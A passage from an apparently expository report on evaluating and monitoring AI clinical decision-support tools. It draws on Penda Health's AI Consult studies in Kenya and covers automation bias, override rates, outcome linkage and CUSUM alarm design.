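Penda later ran a study that shows how to measure clinicians' responses to advice they don't have to approve or reject. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The new version of the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It checked each section of the record, such as the diagnosis, when the clinician finished it, and returned a colour. Green meant no concern, yellow meant optional advice, and red brought up a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. The clinician could then change the decision or leave it alone.

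Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each clinic. After some clinicians left, 57 had the tool and 49 did not. The study covered almost 40,000 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. The first month was for settling in, and the main comparison began on 1 March.

Penda tracked a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final check of at least one section was still red. It resembles an override rate, but it also counts alerts the clinician never saw or didn't read, and its denominator includes visits with no alert.

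AI Consult ran in shadow mode for the clinicians without access, so Penda logged the alerts they would have received. At the start, the alerts were having little effect, as both groups left 35–40% of visits in red. About 45% of visits by clinicians with the tool began in red and fewer ended that way, but the rate also fell during visits by clinicians who saw no alerts, presumably because they filled in more of the record as they went along. Without the comparison group, the fall might have been credited to the alerts.

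Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts and thought most were good, so they looked for reasons clinicians weren't acting on them. One reason was that the tool answered too slowly when many clinicians used it at once, and engineers had to bring the average response time down to under three seconds. Another was that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda coached them to write notes during the visit, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool and recognised those who used it well. It also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peer group they fell in, and many were surprised by their position.

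The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. The share of visits that *began* in red also fell in the group with the tool, from 45% to 35%, which suggests clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians at the 10th percentile went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none, but those at the 90th percentile got worse towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect this last group had disengaged.

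A lower left-in-red rate shows only that the AI had fewer objections. To find out whether care had improved, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, clinicians with AI Consult made relatively fewer errors of every kind:

| Type of error | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% |
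| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% |

During the first month, when clinicians were mostly not acting on the alerts, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, and the confidence interval included zero. This supports the view that the later improvement came from clinicians responding to the tool.

Physicians rating the visits found a treatment error in 68.1% of those where the treatment check ended in red, compared with 54.0% for yellow and 33.6% for green. A red result was therefore informative, but in almost a third of the visits where clinicians left the treatment in red, the raters found no meaningful error, so the clinician may have been right to ignore the alert. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour, so a final red result was no more a sign of error than a green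 one.

The error results warrant caution. The physicians rated the notes without observing the visits. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end, so part of the apparent improvement, especially in history-taking, may be better documentation. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, funded the study and took part in the analysis. Patients' own reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups.

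Clinicians' ratings would have made the tool look better. They clicked thumbs up on 94.5% of the responses they rated, but they rated only 12.5% of responses. One safety report concerned an infant with low oxygen who died during the first month, after AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements, and the pop-ups did not always appear, so "shown" in a log may mean only that the software tried to display an alert.

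### Good advice or automation bias

If the blood-pressure agent's override rate falls from 8% to 5%, the obvious explanation is that the agent has improved. If its error rate drops from 5% to 1% while clinicians still catch 80% of errors, the formula gives an override rate of 5%, and they miss 12 errors a month instead of 60.

The other explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. If the agent still gets 5% wrong but clinicians now catch only 20% of the errors, the override rate is again 5%, but 240 errors get through. Clinicians who have stopped checking would probably also reject good advice less often, which would lower the rate further and make the agent look even better.

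A 20% catch rate is plausible, because inexperienced radiologists did about that badly in an experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These percentages don't transfer directly to a clinic, since the AI was simulated and 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. But the drop among very experienced readers was large enough that experience alone is not a sufficient safeguard.

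*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not reliably help. It also cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy below what they achieved unaided. Checking whether a dose is safe with a patient's kidney function and four other medicines takes longer than checking a blood-pressure reading, so automation bias may be strongest where the agent's errors matter most.

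Some field evidence suggests otherwise. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some physicians saw patients with a chatbot's help. An algorithm did little better than chance at distinguishing these physicians' notes from those written without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about automation bias, because a physician who thinks independently in most cases but defers to the AI in the few where it is wrong would still produce notes that look normal overall.

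Automation bias also causes errors that override rates can't include. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. If the blood-pressure agent doesn't mention a dangerously high potassium result, a clinician who has come to rely on it for such warnings may miss the result, and the override rate won't include this error because there was no recommendation to override.

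A clinician who accepts 95% of an agent's recommendations may be reviewing them carefully or approving nearly everything. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, a careful clinician who catches 90% of its errors and rejects 3% of its good advice will accept about 95%. The team needs other evidence to tell the two kinds of clinician apart. Singh and colleagues regard acceptances from a clinician with this rate as almost worthless as evidence, which goes too far if the rate is all the team knows about the clinician.

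### Tests that separate the two

The easiest way to check whether clinicians read cases before approving them is to look at review time, which the decision log already contains. A single fast approval is weak evidence, but a pattern across cases is more informative. A clinician is probably reading the cases if she spends nine seconds on simple ones and a minute on those with a missing potassium result, but probably not if she spends nine seconds on every case.

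The times should come from the log, because people are poor judges of how long they take. In the MedAgentBrief pilot, nearly a third of physicians thought the agent saved them more than 15 minutes per summary, but the median saving measured in the record system was about three minutes and was not statistically significant. At Penda, the median visit was 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, and the gap was wider in visits where the tool ran more often. This is consistent with clinicians stopping to deal with its advice. Time doesn't measure whether clinicians reached the right decision, and a window may stay open only because they were interrupted.

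*Blinded second review* is slower but measures errors more directly. Another clinician uses the information available at the time to decide what to do, without seeing the agent's recommendation or the first clinician's response. Seeing the recommendation could expose the second clinician to the same automation bias. The sample has to include approvals. In a random sample of 300 approvals, the team should expect about 3 errors with the better agent in the earlier example and 19 with the worse one.

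The reviewers will make mistakes too. If they catch 80% of errors and object to 4.2% of good recommendations, they will flag about 15 of the 300 cases with the better agent and 27 with the worse one. Most of the 15 would be false alarms. A third clinician should therefore settle the disagreements, especially since Penda's raters agreed so little. At five minutes a case, the first round of reviews would take 25 hours a month, or 75 minutes per clinic. That seems a reasonable amount of time for checking an agent that changes medicines.

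*Known test cases* measure the catch rate, *s*. The team writes fictional cases in which the agent's recommendation is wrong in a specific way and puts them in the normal queue. Software blocks any resulting orders from reaching a pharmacy. Clinicians should know that test cases exist but not which ones they are. The cases must be rare, because a clinician who expects one will check more carefully than usual.

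The tests work best in combination. Suppose that blinded reviewers judge 252 of the month's 479 overrides to be right, and that clinicians catch 21 of 50 test errors, or 42%. The total number of errors is then about 252 divided by 0.42, or 600, so clinicians missed about 348. With only 50 test cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 56%, which puts the number of missed errors between about 200 and 620. Even the low end is more than three times the 60 that the team would have expected. The calculation assumes that the test errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, which is more likely if the team bases them on errors from earlier reviews.

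The Penda trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues shows how much a second review can add to a count of overrides. Their panel rated about 92% of the 1,000 red alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but judged 71.6% of clinicians' decisions on whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. Since the panel rated only 82 pieces of advice as neutral or worse, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved advice it considered safe. The main problem seems to have been that clinicians did not fully act on good advice, the opposite of automation bias. The audit of the earlier version had found harmful advice in the final notes, so both problems can occur at the same organisation.

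### Rates for individual clinicians

Monitoring overrides works better if the team knows which clinician made each decision, but clinicians have good reason to object. A record of how often they disagree with the software, and how many seconds they take, is a form of surveillance. The override rate can also become a target. Clinicians can lower it most easily by approving everything, or reject a few harmless recommendations each week if managers treat a low rate as a sign of laziness.

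The numbers are also too small to rank clinicians fairly. If five clinicians share a clinic's 300 monthly recommendations, each reviews 60 and overrides about five on average. Chance alone will usually put a typical clinician's count anywhere from one to nine, a rate of 2% to 15%. A clinician who takes the hardest patients will also override more often.

Penda's experience is the best evidence against the objection. Penda gave clinicians their individual rates, and physicians who didn't know those rates found fewer errors in the same period. But Penda also sped up the tool and introduced coaching at about the same time, so the feedback's contribution is unclear. The feedback also rewarded agreement with the AI, which is risky when some alerts are wrong. In the later trial, the panel rated 4.2% of red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and a clinician trying to improve her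 ranking has a reason to follow those too.

Without data on individual clinicians, a clinic can also miss safety problems. Its override rate may look normal because four clinicians check carefully while a fifth approves everything. An average also hides the clinicians in Singh and colleagues' example, who avoid an unfamiliar drug and need to be taught how to use it.

A reasonable compromise is to collect the data but restrict who sees it. Clinicians would see their own figures, covering at least three months, with the cases behind them, and could discuss them with a colleague who has no say over their pay or promotion. Managers would see figures only for whole clinics. Nobody would have a target for the override rate. If the clinics want a number to improve, the share of test errors that clinicians catch is a better choice. They would also need to track how often clinicians reject correct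 test cases, because a clinician could catch every error by rejecting everything.

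## Linking decisions to patient outcomes

A second clinician can judge whether a recommendation was sensible, but the clinic has to follow the patient to find out whether it helped. Each entry in the decision log has an outcome key, such as K-90312 for the lisinopril recommendation. A separate table, which the clinic keeps under strict privacy controls, matches this key to the patient's record number. Software uses the table to find the patient's later records and adds them to the log with their dates.

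Staff also need to search back from patient outcomes to the agent's earlier cases. For example, when a patient goes into hospital with dangerously high potassium, staff should look up every case the agent handled for that patient in the preceding weeks. This can uncover refusals and missed warnings, which a search that starts from the agent's recommendations would not find.

| Record | How the clinic finds it | Typical delay | What it misses |
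|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | Record number and sample time | Hours to days | Patients whom nobody tested |
| Hospital admissions | Messages from hospitals, or insurance claims | A day to several months | Hospitals that share no data with the clinic |
| Deaths | The clinic's own records, or a death register | Days to months | Often the cause, or the part a medicine played |
| Complaints | Staff match the name and date by hand | Weeks to months | Patients who don't connect the harm with the medicine |
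| Incident reports | A case code, if the reporter includes one | Unpredictable | Events that nobody recognised or had time to report |

One event can follow several recommendations. If the agent raised a dose in March and again in April, and the patient went into hospital in May, the clinic should link the admission to both decisions but count it once. A clinician then has to judge whether the medicine was a likely cause, since a patient who takes blood-pressure tablets may break a hip or catch pneumonia for unrelated reasons.

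IHI considers this kind of linkage the best way to find out whether a tool benefits patients, but warns that most health systems lack the staff or money to do it comprehensively. The twenty clinics could reasonably start with potassium results and admissions, which software can collect with little manual work.

### Time windows and missing records

A short time window misses slow harms, while a long one includes more unrelated events. Suppose that about 100 of the patients covered by the month's 6,000 recommendations would be admitted to hospital within 30 days whatever the agent did. If the agent's errors cause six more admissions, all within two weeks, then at that rate a 14-day window will contain those six and about 47 others, and a 90-day window will contain the same six and about 300 others. The number of unrelated admissions typically varies by chance by about 7 in the 14-day window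 and about 17 in the 90-day window, so the six extra admissions are much harder to detect in the longer one.

A 14-day window can't detect a stroke two years after the agent left a dose too low. Benefits can also take longer to appear. Michigan Public reports that Vyonne Njeri, a Kenyan clinician, credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the defect and prescribed medicines, and the child may still need surgery. Two weeks of follow-up would have captured little of this. The clinics need a separate window for each outcome, perhaps four weeks for potassium and three months for blood pressure. They should set these windows before anyone sees the results.

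Delay can also make recent months look safer than they were. On 31 March, a patient from 1 March has had 30 days of follow-up, while a patient from 30 March has had one. Only about half of the expected 100 admissions will have happened. If a dashboard shows this figure beside February's complete total, admissions will appear to have halved. The team should either wait until every patient's follow-up period has ended or compare both months after the same length of follow-up.

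*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome while the final one isn't yet known, such as survival at 5 days for a model that predicts survival at 30 days. For the blood-pressure agent, an abnormal potassium test at two weeks could be an early sign of trouble. The risk is that the early measure improves and the later one doesn't.

The clinics may miss admissions when patients seek care elsewhere. If 40 of the 100 admissions are to hospitals that send the clinics no data, the clinics will count 60. They can still follow the trend as long as the missing share stays the same. But if one of those hospitals joins the data exchange and 20 more admissions become visible, the count will rise by a third with no change in harm. The team should therefore log the date of every new data connection.

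Phoning patients works much better but takes more work. In the randomised trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues had research assistants call every patient 3 and 14 days after the visit, and keep calling daily if nobody answered. They lost contact with only 90 of about 9,700 patients, but 61 of the 90 had seen a clinician with the tool and 29 had seen one without it. If all 61 had fared badly, the failure rate with the tool would have been 3.4% instead of the reported 2.2%. That assumption is extreme, but losing even 1% of patients matters when the outcome affects only 2%.

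### Correct warnings that look false

Suppose the agent warns each month that 200 patients will probably develop dangerously high potassium within 30 days if their medicines stay the same. If clinicians did nothing, 80 of them would. The warning's positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are correct, is 40%.

Clinicians change the medicines of 150 of the 200 patients. If they choose these patients without regard to risk, the 150 include 60 of the 80 who would otherwise have had an event, and the change prevents 48 of those events. The log then shows 32 events, 12 among the treated patients and 20 among the rest, so the warnings appear to be right 16% of the time. If clinicians had acted on all 200 warnings with the same success, the figure would have been 8%. The more often clinicians act on the agent's warnings, the less accurate the warnings appear, even though their quality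 is the same.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, call these treatments confounding medical interventions. Their motivating example is TREWS, a sepsis warning system that led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and was associated with fewer deaths in hospital. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a simulation to estimate the size of the distortion. When the AI raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured positive predictive value was about 65% too low in relative terms, and sensitivity (the share of events that the model predicted) was about 40% too low. They worry that a hospital could abandon an effective model because of this, and the danger seems real for any committee that looks only at accuracy.

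Looking only at the 50 patients whose medicines stayed the same gives the correct rate here, 40% (20 of 50), only because clinicians chose whom to treat without regard to risk. Good clinicians take risk into account. If they had treated the patients in most danger, the treated group might have included 72 of the 80 patients who would have had the event without treatment, leaving 8 events among the 50 untreated patients, or 16%.

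Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show that outcomes in untreated patients can still reveal a *change* in performance under either of two assumptions. The first is that treated and untreated patients with the same predicted risk and other recorded characteristics would have had similar outcomes without treatment. The second, weaker assumption allows clinicians to act on unrecorded information, provided the resulting bias stays constant. In the example, a monitor that always reads 16% when the true figure is 40% cannot measure accuracy, but it can still detect a fall.

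Their simulations also tested what happens when clinicians trust the model too much and treat nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. If the model's performance had worsened mainly for high-risk patients, detecting the change took much longer because few of those patients remained untreated. If performance had worsened just as much for low-risk patients, excessive trust made little difference to detection time.

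Ansari and colleagues propose adding the prevented events back. With 32 observed and 48 prevented, the corrected figure is 80 out of 200, or 40%. The number prevented is difficult to establish because it requires estimating the treatment's effect from patients who did and did not receive it, and assuming that the records contain every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. The method also covers only a single yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it is poorly suited to an agent that advises on the same patient month after month.

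Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, say that the negative predictive value, the share of patients with no warning who stay well, will look too high. Ansari and colleagues say that treatment doesn't distort it. Their conclusions differ because Feng and colleagues ask how patients would fare under one specified treatment, while Ansari and colleagues ask how they would have fared under the care given before the AI was introduced. Ansari and colleagues also assume that the AI affects treatment only through its warnings. A clinician who relaxes when no warning appears would break that assumption.

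### Outcomes known only for some patients

Suppose the clinics increase the lisinopril dose of 1,000 patients in a month, and 400 of them have a potassium test within the next four weeks. Potassium is too high in 24 patients, or 6% of those tested. Dividing by all 1,000 gives 2.4%, but that assumes none of the 600 untested patients has high potassium.

Diagnostic researchers have called this problem verification bias since at least the 1980s. If only patients who test positive get a biopsy, nobody learns which negative results were wrong. An AI can make the problem worse by influencing who gets tested. If clinicians order more potassium tests after a warning, they will find more high results in the patients who were flagged, and the warnings will look more accurate than they are.

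*Weighting* can correct for unequal testing when the clinics know which patients were likely to be tested. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients have kidney disease. The clinics tested 160 of them and found 16 high results, and tested 240 of the other 800 and found 8. Each tested patient with kidney disease then counts as 1.25 patients (200 divided by 160), and each of the other tested patients counts as 3.33 (800 divided by 240). The 16 high results become 20 and the 8 become about 27, for a total of about 47 among 1,000 patients, or 4.7%.

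This works only if the tested patients in each group resemble the untested ones. If clinicians mostly tested those who complained of weakness, 4.7% is still too high. Every kind of patient must also have some chance of being tested. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that hospitals often allocate care by a fixed rule, such as a follow-up call for everyone above a certain risk score. If the clinics tested everyone with kidney disease and nobody else, no weight could recover the missing 800. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that a similar gap becomes more likely as an algorithm gets more accurate, because clinicians follow it more closely.

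A *random audit* needs fewer assumptions. The clinics could pick 60 of the 600 untested patients at random and ask them to come in. If 3 have high potassium, about 30 of the 600 probably do, which makes 54 in total, or 5.4%. Because the audit is so small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. The clinics also have to persuade nearly all 60 to attend, or the audit will have the same problem of untested patients.

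Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest a similar audit for UK radiology. They consider a system that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, which UK law currently prohibits because a human must sign off each report. Hospitals usually check quality by comparing radiologists' readings, which would no longer be possible for these X-rays, so radiologists would report a random sample of those the AI had called normal. Nash and colleagues doubt that incident reports would be enough, because staff report few of their problems with medical devices.

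The sample has to be large, because the errors should be rare. If the AI were wrong about 1 in 200 of the X-rays it labelled normal and radiologists re-read 300 of them, they would expect to find one or two errors and would have a 22% chance of finding none. Radiologists also have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray, so some apparent errors would be differences of opinion.

For the blood-pressure agent, the audit should cover the roughly 5,520 recommendations a month that clinicians approve. The blinded review described earlier checks whether those decisions were right. An outcome audit would phone the 300 patients in that review and arrange any missing tests. Each patient represents 18.4 approvals, so three harms in the audit would suggest about 55 among all 5,520. Because the team chose the sample itself, it can calculate this weighting without guessing at clinicians' habits.

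### Sicker patients and overrides

Comparing patients whose clinicians approved the agent's advice with patients whose clinicians overrode it can mislead if one group is frailer than the other. In the example below, frail patients have a 5% chance of going into hospital within 30 days and everyone else has a 1% chance, whether or not the clinician overrides the advice.

| | Recommendations | Overridden | Admissions after override | Admissions after approval |
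|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail patients | 1,000 | 280 (28%) | 14 of 280 (5%) | 36 of 720 (5%) |
| Other patients | 5,000 | 200 (4%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 48 of 4,800 (1%) |
| All patients | 6,000 | 480 (8%) | 16 of 480 (3.3%) | 84 of 5,520 (1.5%) |

In the bottom row, admissions are more than twice as common after an override because clinicians override more often for frail patients, who are admitted more often anyway. Overriding made no difference to any patient, but a manager who saw only that row might tell clinicians to trust the agent more.

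In this example, comparing frail patients only with other frail patients removes the gap. In a real clinic, the gap would probably shrink but not disappear, because clinicians override partly for unrecorded reasons, such as a patient looking unwell, and the analysis can't adjust for these. A reliable estimate of how overrides affect patients needs a comparison in which something other than the clinician's judgement decides which care each patient gets.

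### Comparing patients with and without the agent

Shadow mode prevents clinicians' responses to warnings from distorting the results, because they never see the agent's advice. If the agent silently flags 200 patients and 80 of them develop high potassium under ordinary care, its positive predictive value is 40%. Clinicians will still spot and treat some at-risk patients on their own, so this figure measures what the warnings add to existing care. It goes out of date after launch. Chen and colleagues mention temporarily pausing an intervention to collect new data, but the staff who deliver it would then need other work.

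A staggered rollout can measure the effect on patients. The twenty clinics might start in four groups of five, two months apart, in random order. Suppose the first five clinics have 1,500 eligible patients and 25 admissions a month, and winter raises admissions to 30 just as the agent is introduced. In a before-and-after comparison, the agent would appear to have caused five admissions. If admissions also rise by a fifth at the fifteen clinics still waiting, the agent probably didn't cause the increase. The comparison must include all eligible patients, not just those with a recommendation from the agent, because the waiting clinics have no recommendations. It also assumes that nothing else changes at a clinic just as the agent starts. With only 25 admissions, chance can easily produce a difference of five, so this design suits common outcomes such as blood-pressure control better than rare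 harms.

Randomly assigning patients or clinicians to use the AI or not gives the clearest evidence of how it affects patient outcomes. The AI's advice has not altered outcomes in the control group, which doesn't use it, so that group is also the right one for measuring the AI's accuracy. Chen and colleagues show that averaging the accuracy measured in both groups can lead a hospital to choose the worse of two models. They developed a way to reweight patients in the AI group to resemble those in the control group, and it identified the better model more reliably than using the control group alone.

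Randomisation can speed up or slow down the detection of deterioration. In simulations by Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, randomising a follow-up appointment sped up detection when the change affected patients who got the appointment. It slowed detection when the change affected patients who did not get one, because more patients went without an appointment under ordinary practice than under randomisation.

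The main objection to randomising is ethical. Ansari and colleagues argue that once clinicians rely on an AI, withholding its output from randomly chosen patients may put those patients at risk. This argument is persuasive for a tool with proven benefits, but much weaker at launch, when nobody knows whether the agent helps and most patients are not getting it anyway. The clinics should therefore randomise during the rollout, because they may not be able to later.

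### The randomised trial of AI Consult

Penda Health's second study of AI Consult took this approach and, unlike the earlier quality-improvement study, had patient outcomes as its main measure. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. The staff who phoned patients didn't know which clinicians had the tool. Two family physicians, who also didn't know this, judged each reported event, and a third settled any disagreement they couldn't resolve.

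Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The reversal probably reflects the same kind of imbalance as in the override example. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients, and at another they saw 90 of 675. If failure is more common at some clinics than at others, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics.

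The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. A large short-term benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that clinicians could ignore.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from a research centre involved in the work, emphasises better decisions. Physicians rated the treatment plans in clinicians' notes more highly when the clinicians had the tool. But the prescribing and treatment measures that the trial checked separately mostly showed no clear difference, so better notes are weak evidence of better outcomes, at least over two weeks. For example, among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure,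 23 of 132 started treatment when clinicians had the tool, compared with 36 of 153 when they did not, a gap that could easily be chance.

The announcement also calls the tool safe. Fourteen patients with the tool died or went into hospital, compared with 17 without it, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and admissions could take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

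### The rule of three

An agent may still be dangerous after a month with no recorded harm. If each recommendation has a probability *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the 95% upper bound on the harm rate after *n* cases without harm is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For 6,000 recommendations without harm, the bound is 1 in 2,000, so the agent could still be harming up to three patients a month. Excluding a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without harm. The twenty clinics together would need five months to collect them, and a single clinic would need more than eight years.

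The rule assumes that the team would have seen every harm. If it learns of only half, 6,000 clean cases count as 3,000 and the bound doubles to 1 in 1,000. If it learns of one harm in twenty, which can happen when it relies on incident reports, the cases count as 300 and the bound is 1 in 100. An audit that fully followed up 300 randomly chosen patients and found no harm would give the same bound.

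The cases must also be independent and come from the same version of the agent. Twelve recommendations for one patient over a year are less informative than one recommendation for each of twelve patients. If the vendor replaces the model in week three, most of the month's clean cases are evidence about a version no longer in use.

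## Detecting a change in the signals

If clinicians at a clinic override 8% of an AI agent's 300 monthly recommendations, they will record 24 overrides a month on average, but by chance they may record 18 one month and 31 the next. The monitoring team needs a rule for deciding when a high count is worth investigating. Teams traditionally use a control chart, which plots each month's count against an average and an upper limit.

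If the clinic's true override rate rose from 8% to 12%, it would average 36 overrides a month. Control charts usually set the alarm at three standard deviations above the average. One standard deviation, a measure of ordinary chance variation, is about 4.7 overrides here, so the alarm would go off at 39. The clinic would have a false alarm about once in 40 years, but only a one-in-three chance each month of detecting the rise. An alarm at 30 overrides would detect the rise in nearly nine months out of ten, but it would give each clinic a false alarm about every eight months, or two or three a month across all twenty clinics.

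An alarm at 35 overrides is a reasonable compromise, with a false alarm every five years and a 60% chance each month of detecting the rise. But a monthly count has two faults that changing the limit cannot fix. It excludes earlier months, so a clinic could record 34 overrides every month without an alarm. It also delays detection. If an update makes the agent worse on the second of the month, nobody looks at the total for another four weeks.

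### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running score and updates it after every decision. Surgical departments have used it in this way. *Development of a Charting Method to Monitor the Individual Performance of Surgeons* contrasts a single yearly check of each surgeon's results with a CUSUM updated after each operation. The rule is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *w*ₜ)

where *S*ₜ is the score after decision *t* and *w*ₜ is the weight of that decision. The score starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a level chosen in advance.

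The weights come from comparing two hypotheses, here that the override rate is still 8% and that it has risen to 12%. An override is 1.5 times as likely under the second hypothesis, so it adds the natural logarithm of 0.12/0.08, which is 0.405. An acceptance is slightly less likely, so it adds the logarithm of 0.88/0.92, which is −0.044. About nine acceptances cancel out one override. If a clinician overrides the first recommendation, accepts the next five and overrides the seventh, the score rises from 0 to 0.41, falls to 0.18 and rises to 0.59. The score can't fall below zero, because otherwise a long run of acceptances could push it far down and delay a later alarm.

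At an override rate of 8%, the score falls by an average of 0.008 per decision and stays near zero. At 12%, it rises by about 0.0095 per decision, so it would take about 520 decisions to reach the alarm level of 5. That is under two months at one clinic, or under three days across all twenty at their combined rate of about 200 decisions a day. This estimate leaves out the floor at zero, which stops the score from sinking early on. With the floor included, the average is about 430 decisions.

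The team should run a second CUSUM to detect decreases in the override rate, because a decrease may mean that clinicians have stopped checking the agent's decisions. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes this two-sided form, which tracks both increases and decreases. A drop in the override rate from 8% to 5% would take roughly 600 decisions to detect at the same level.

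Small samples can hide such a trend. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring service for chest X-ray AI at two British hospital trusts, using past X-rays. At one trust, four readers accepted the AI's output about 70% of the time at the start and a little over 80% after ten sessions. A statistical model of all four readers together detected the increase, but none of their individual CUSUMs, each covering 180 readings, crossed its limit. Nobody had established the correct answers for these X-rays, so it is unclear whether the readers became complacent or learned when to trust the AI.

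A CUSUM also can't tell why a rate has changed. In the earlier example, clinicians overrode 28% of recommendations for frail patients and 4% for everyone else. If frail patients went from one-sixth of the cases to one-third, the overall rate would rise from 8% to 12% with no change in the agent or the clinicians. The *risk-adjusted* CUSUM, set out in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, deals with this by giving each patient their own weights:

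*w* = *y* · ln *Q* − ln(1 − *π* + *Qπ*)

Here *π* is the expected chance of an override for that kind of patient, *y* is 1 for an override and 0 for an acceptance, and *Q* is the factor by which the odds rise in the change the team wants to detect. A rise from 8% to 12% multiplies the odds by 1.57. For a frail patient, an override adds 0.30 to the score and an acceptance subtracts 0.15. For anyone else, an override adds 0.43 and an acceptance subtracts 0.02. With these weights, an increase in frail patients would not raise the score.

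The adjustment covers only the factors that the team records. Luis and colleagues adjusted only for age and sex. A change in how clinicians respond to a model can also cause false alarms. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, clinicians began to follow a model's risk scores more closely partway through. The extra treatment changed which predictions came true, and a simple CUSUM of the model's errors produced far more false alarms than intended.

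### False alarms and repeated tests

At level 5, the override CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 20,000 decisions. A single clinic would have a false alarm less than once every five years. A chart combining all twenty clinics would have one roughly every three months, because it records decisions twenty times as fast. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* stresses such differences in patient numbers when comparing hospitals.

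Raising the level by 1 makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and adds about 105 decisions to the average detection time. Level 8 is clearly the better choice for the combined chart, which would give a false alarm about every six years and still detect the rise in under four days. A single clinic using level 8 would wait two and a half months to detect the rise, instead of about six weeks.

*KAISEN* (2026) measured the same trade-off with clinical risk models for 16 diseases. Its CUSUM monitored 40 successive windows of data in each of 48 runs, with a shift inserted halfway. Raising the alarm level from 4 to 8 standard deviations cut total false alarms from 59 to 11. The CUSUM also detected the shift in fewer runs, 38 instead of 41, and its average delay rose from about 1.5 windows to 2.9.

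The number of false alarms grows with the number of signals tested. If the team tests 10 signals at each of 20 clinics every month, it performs 2,400 tests a year. At the usual 5% significance level, about 120 of them, or ten a month, will give a false alarm even if nothing has changed.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests a month, the threshold for each test is 0.025%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a month to at most 5%, but raises the number of overrides needed to trigger an alarm at one clinic from 33 to 43. The chance of detecting a rise in the override rate to 12% in a given month falls from 73% to about 13%.

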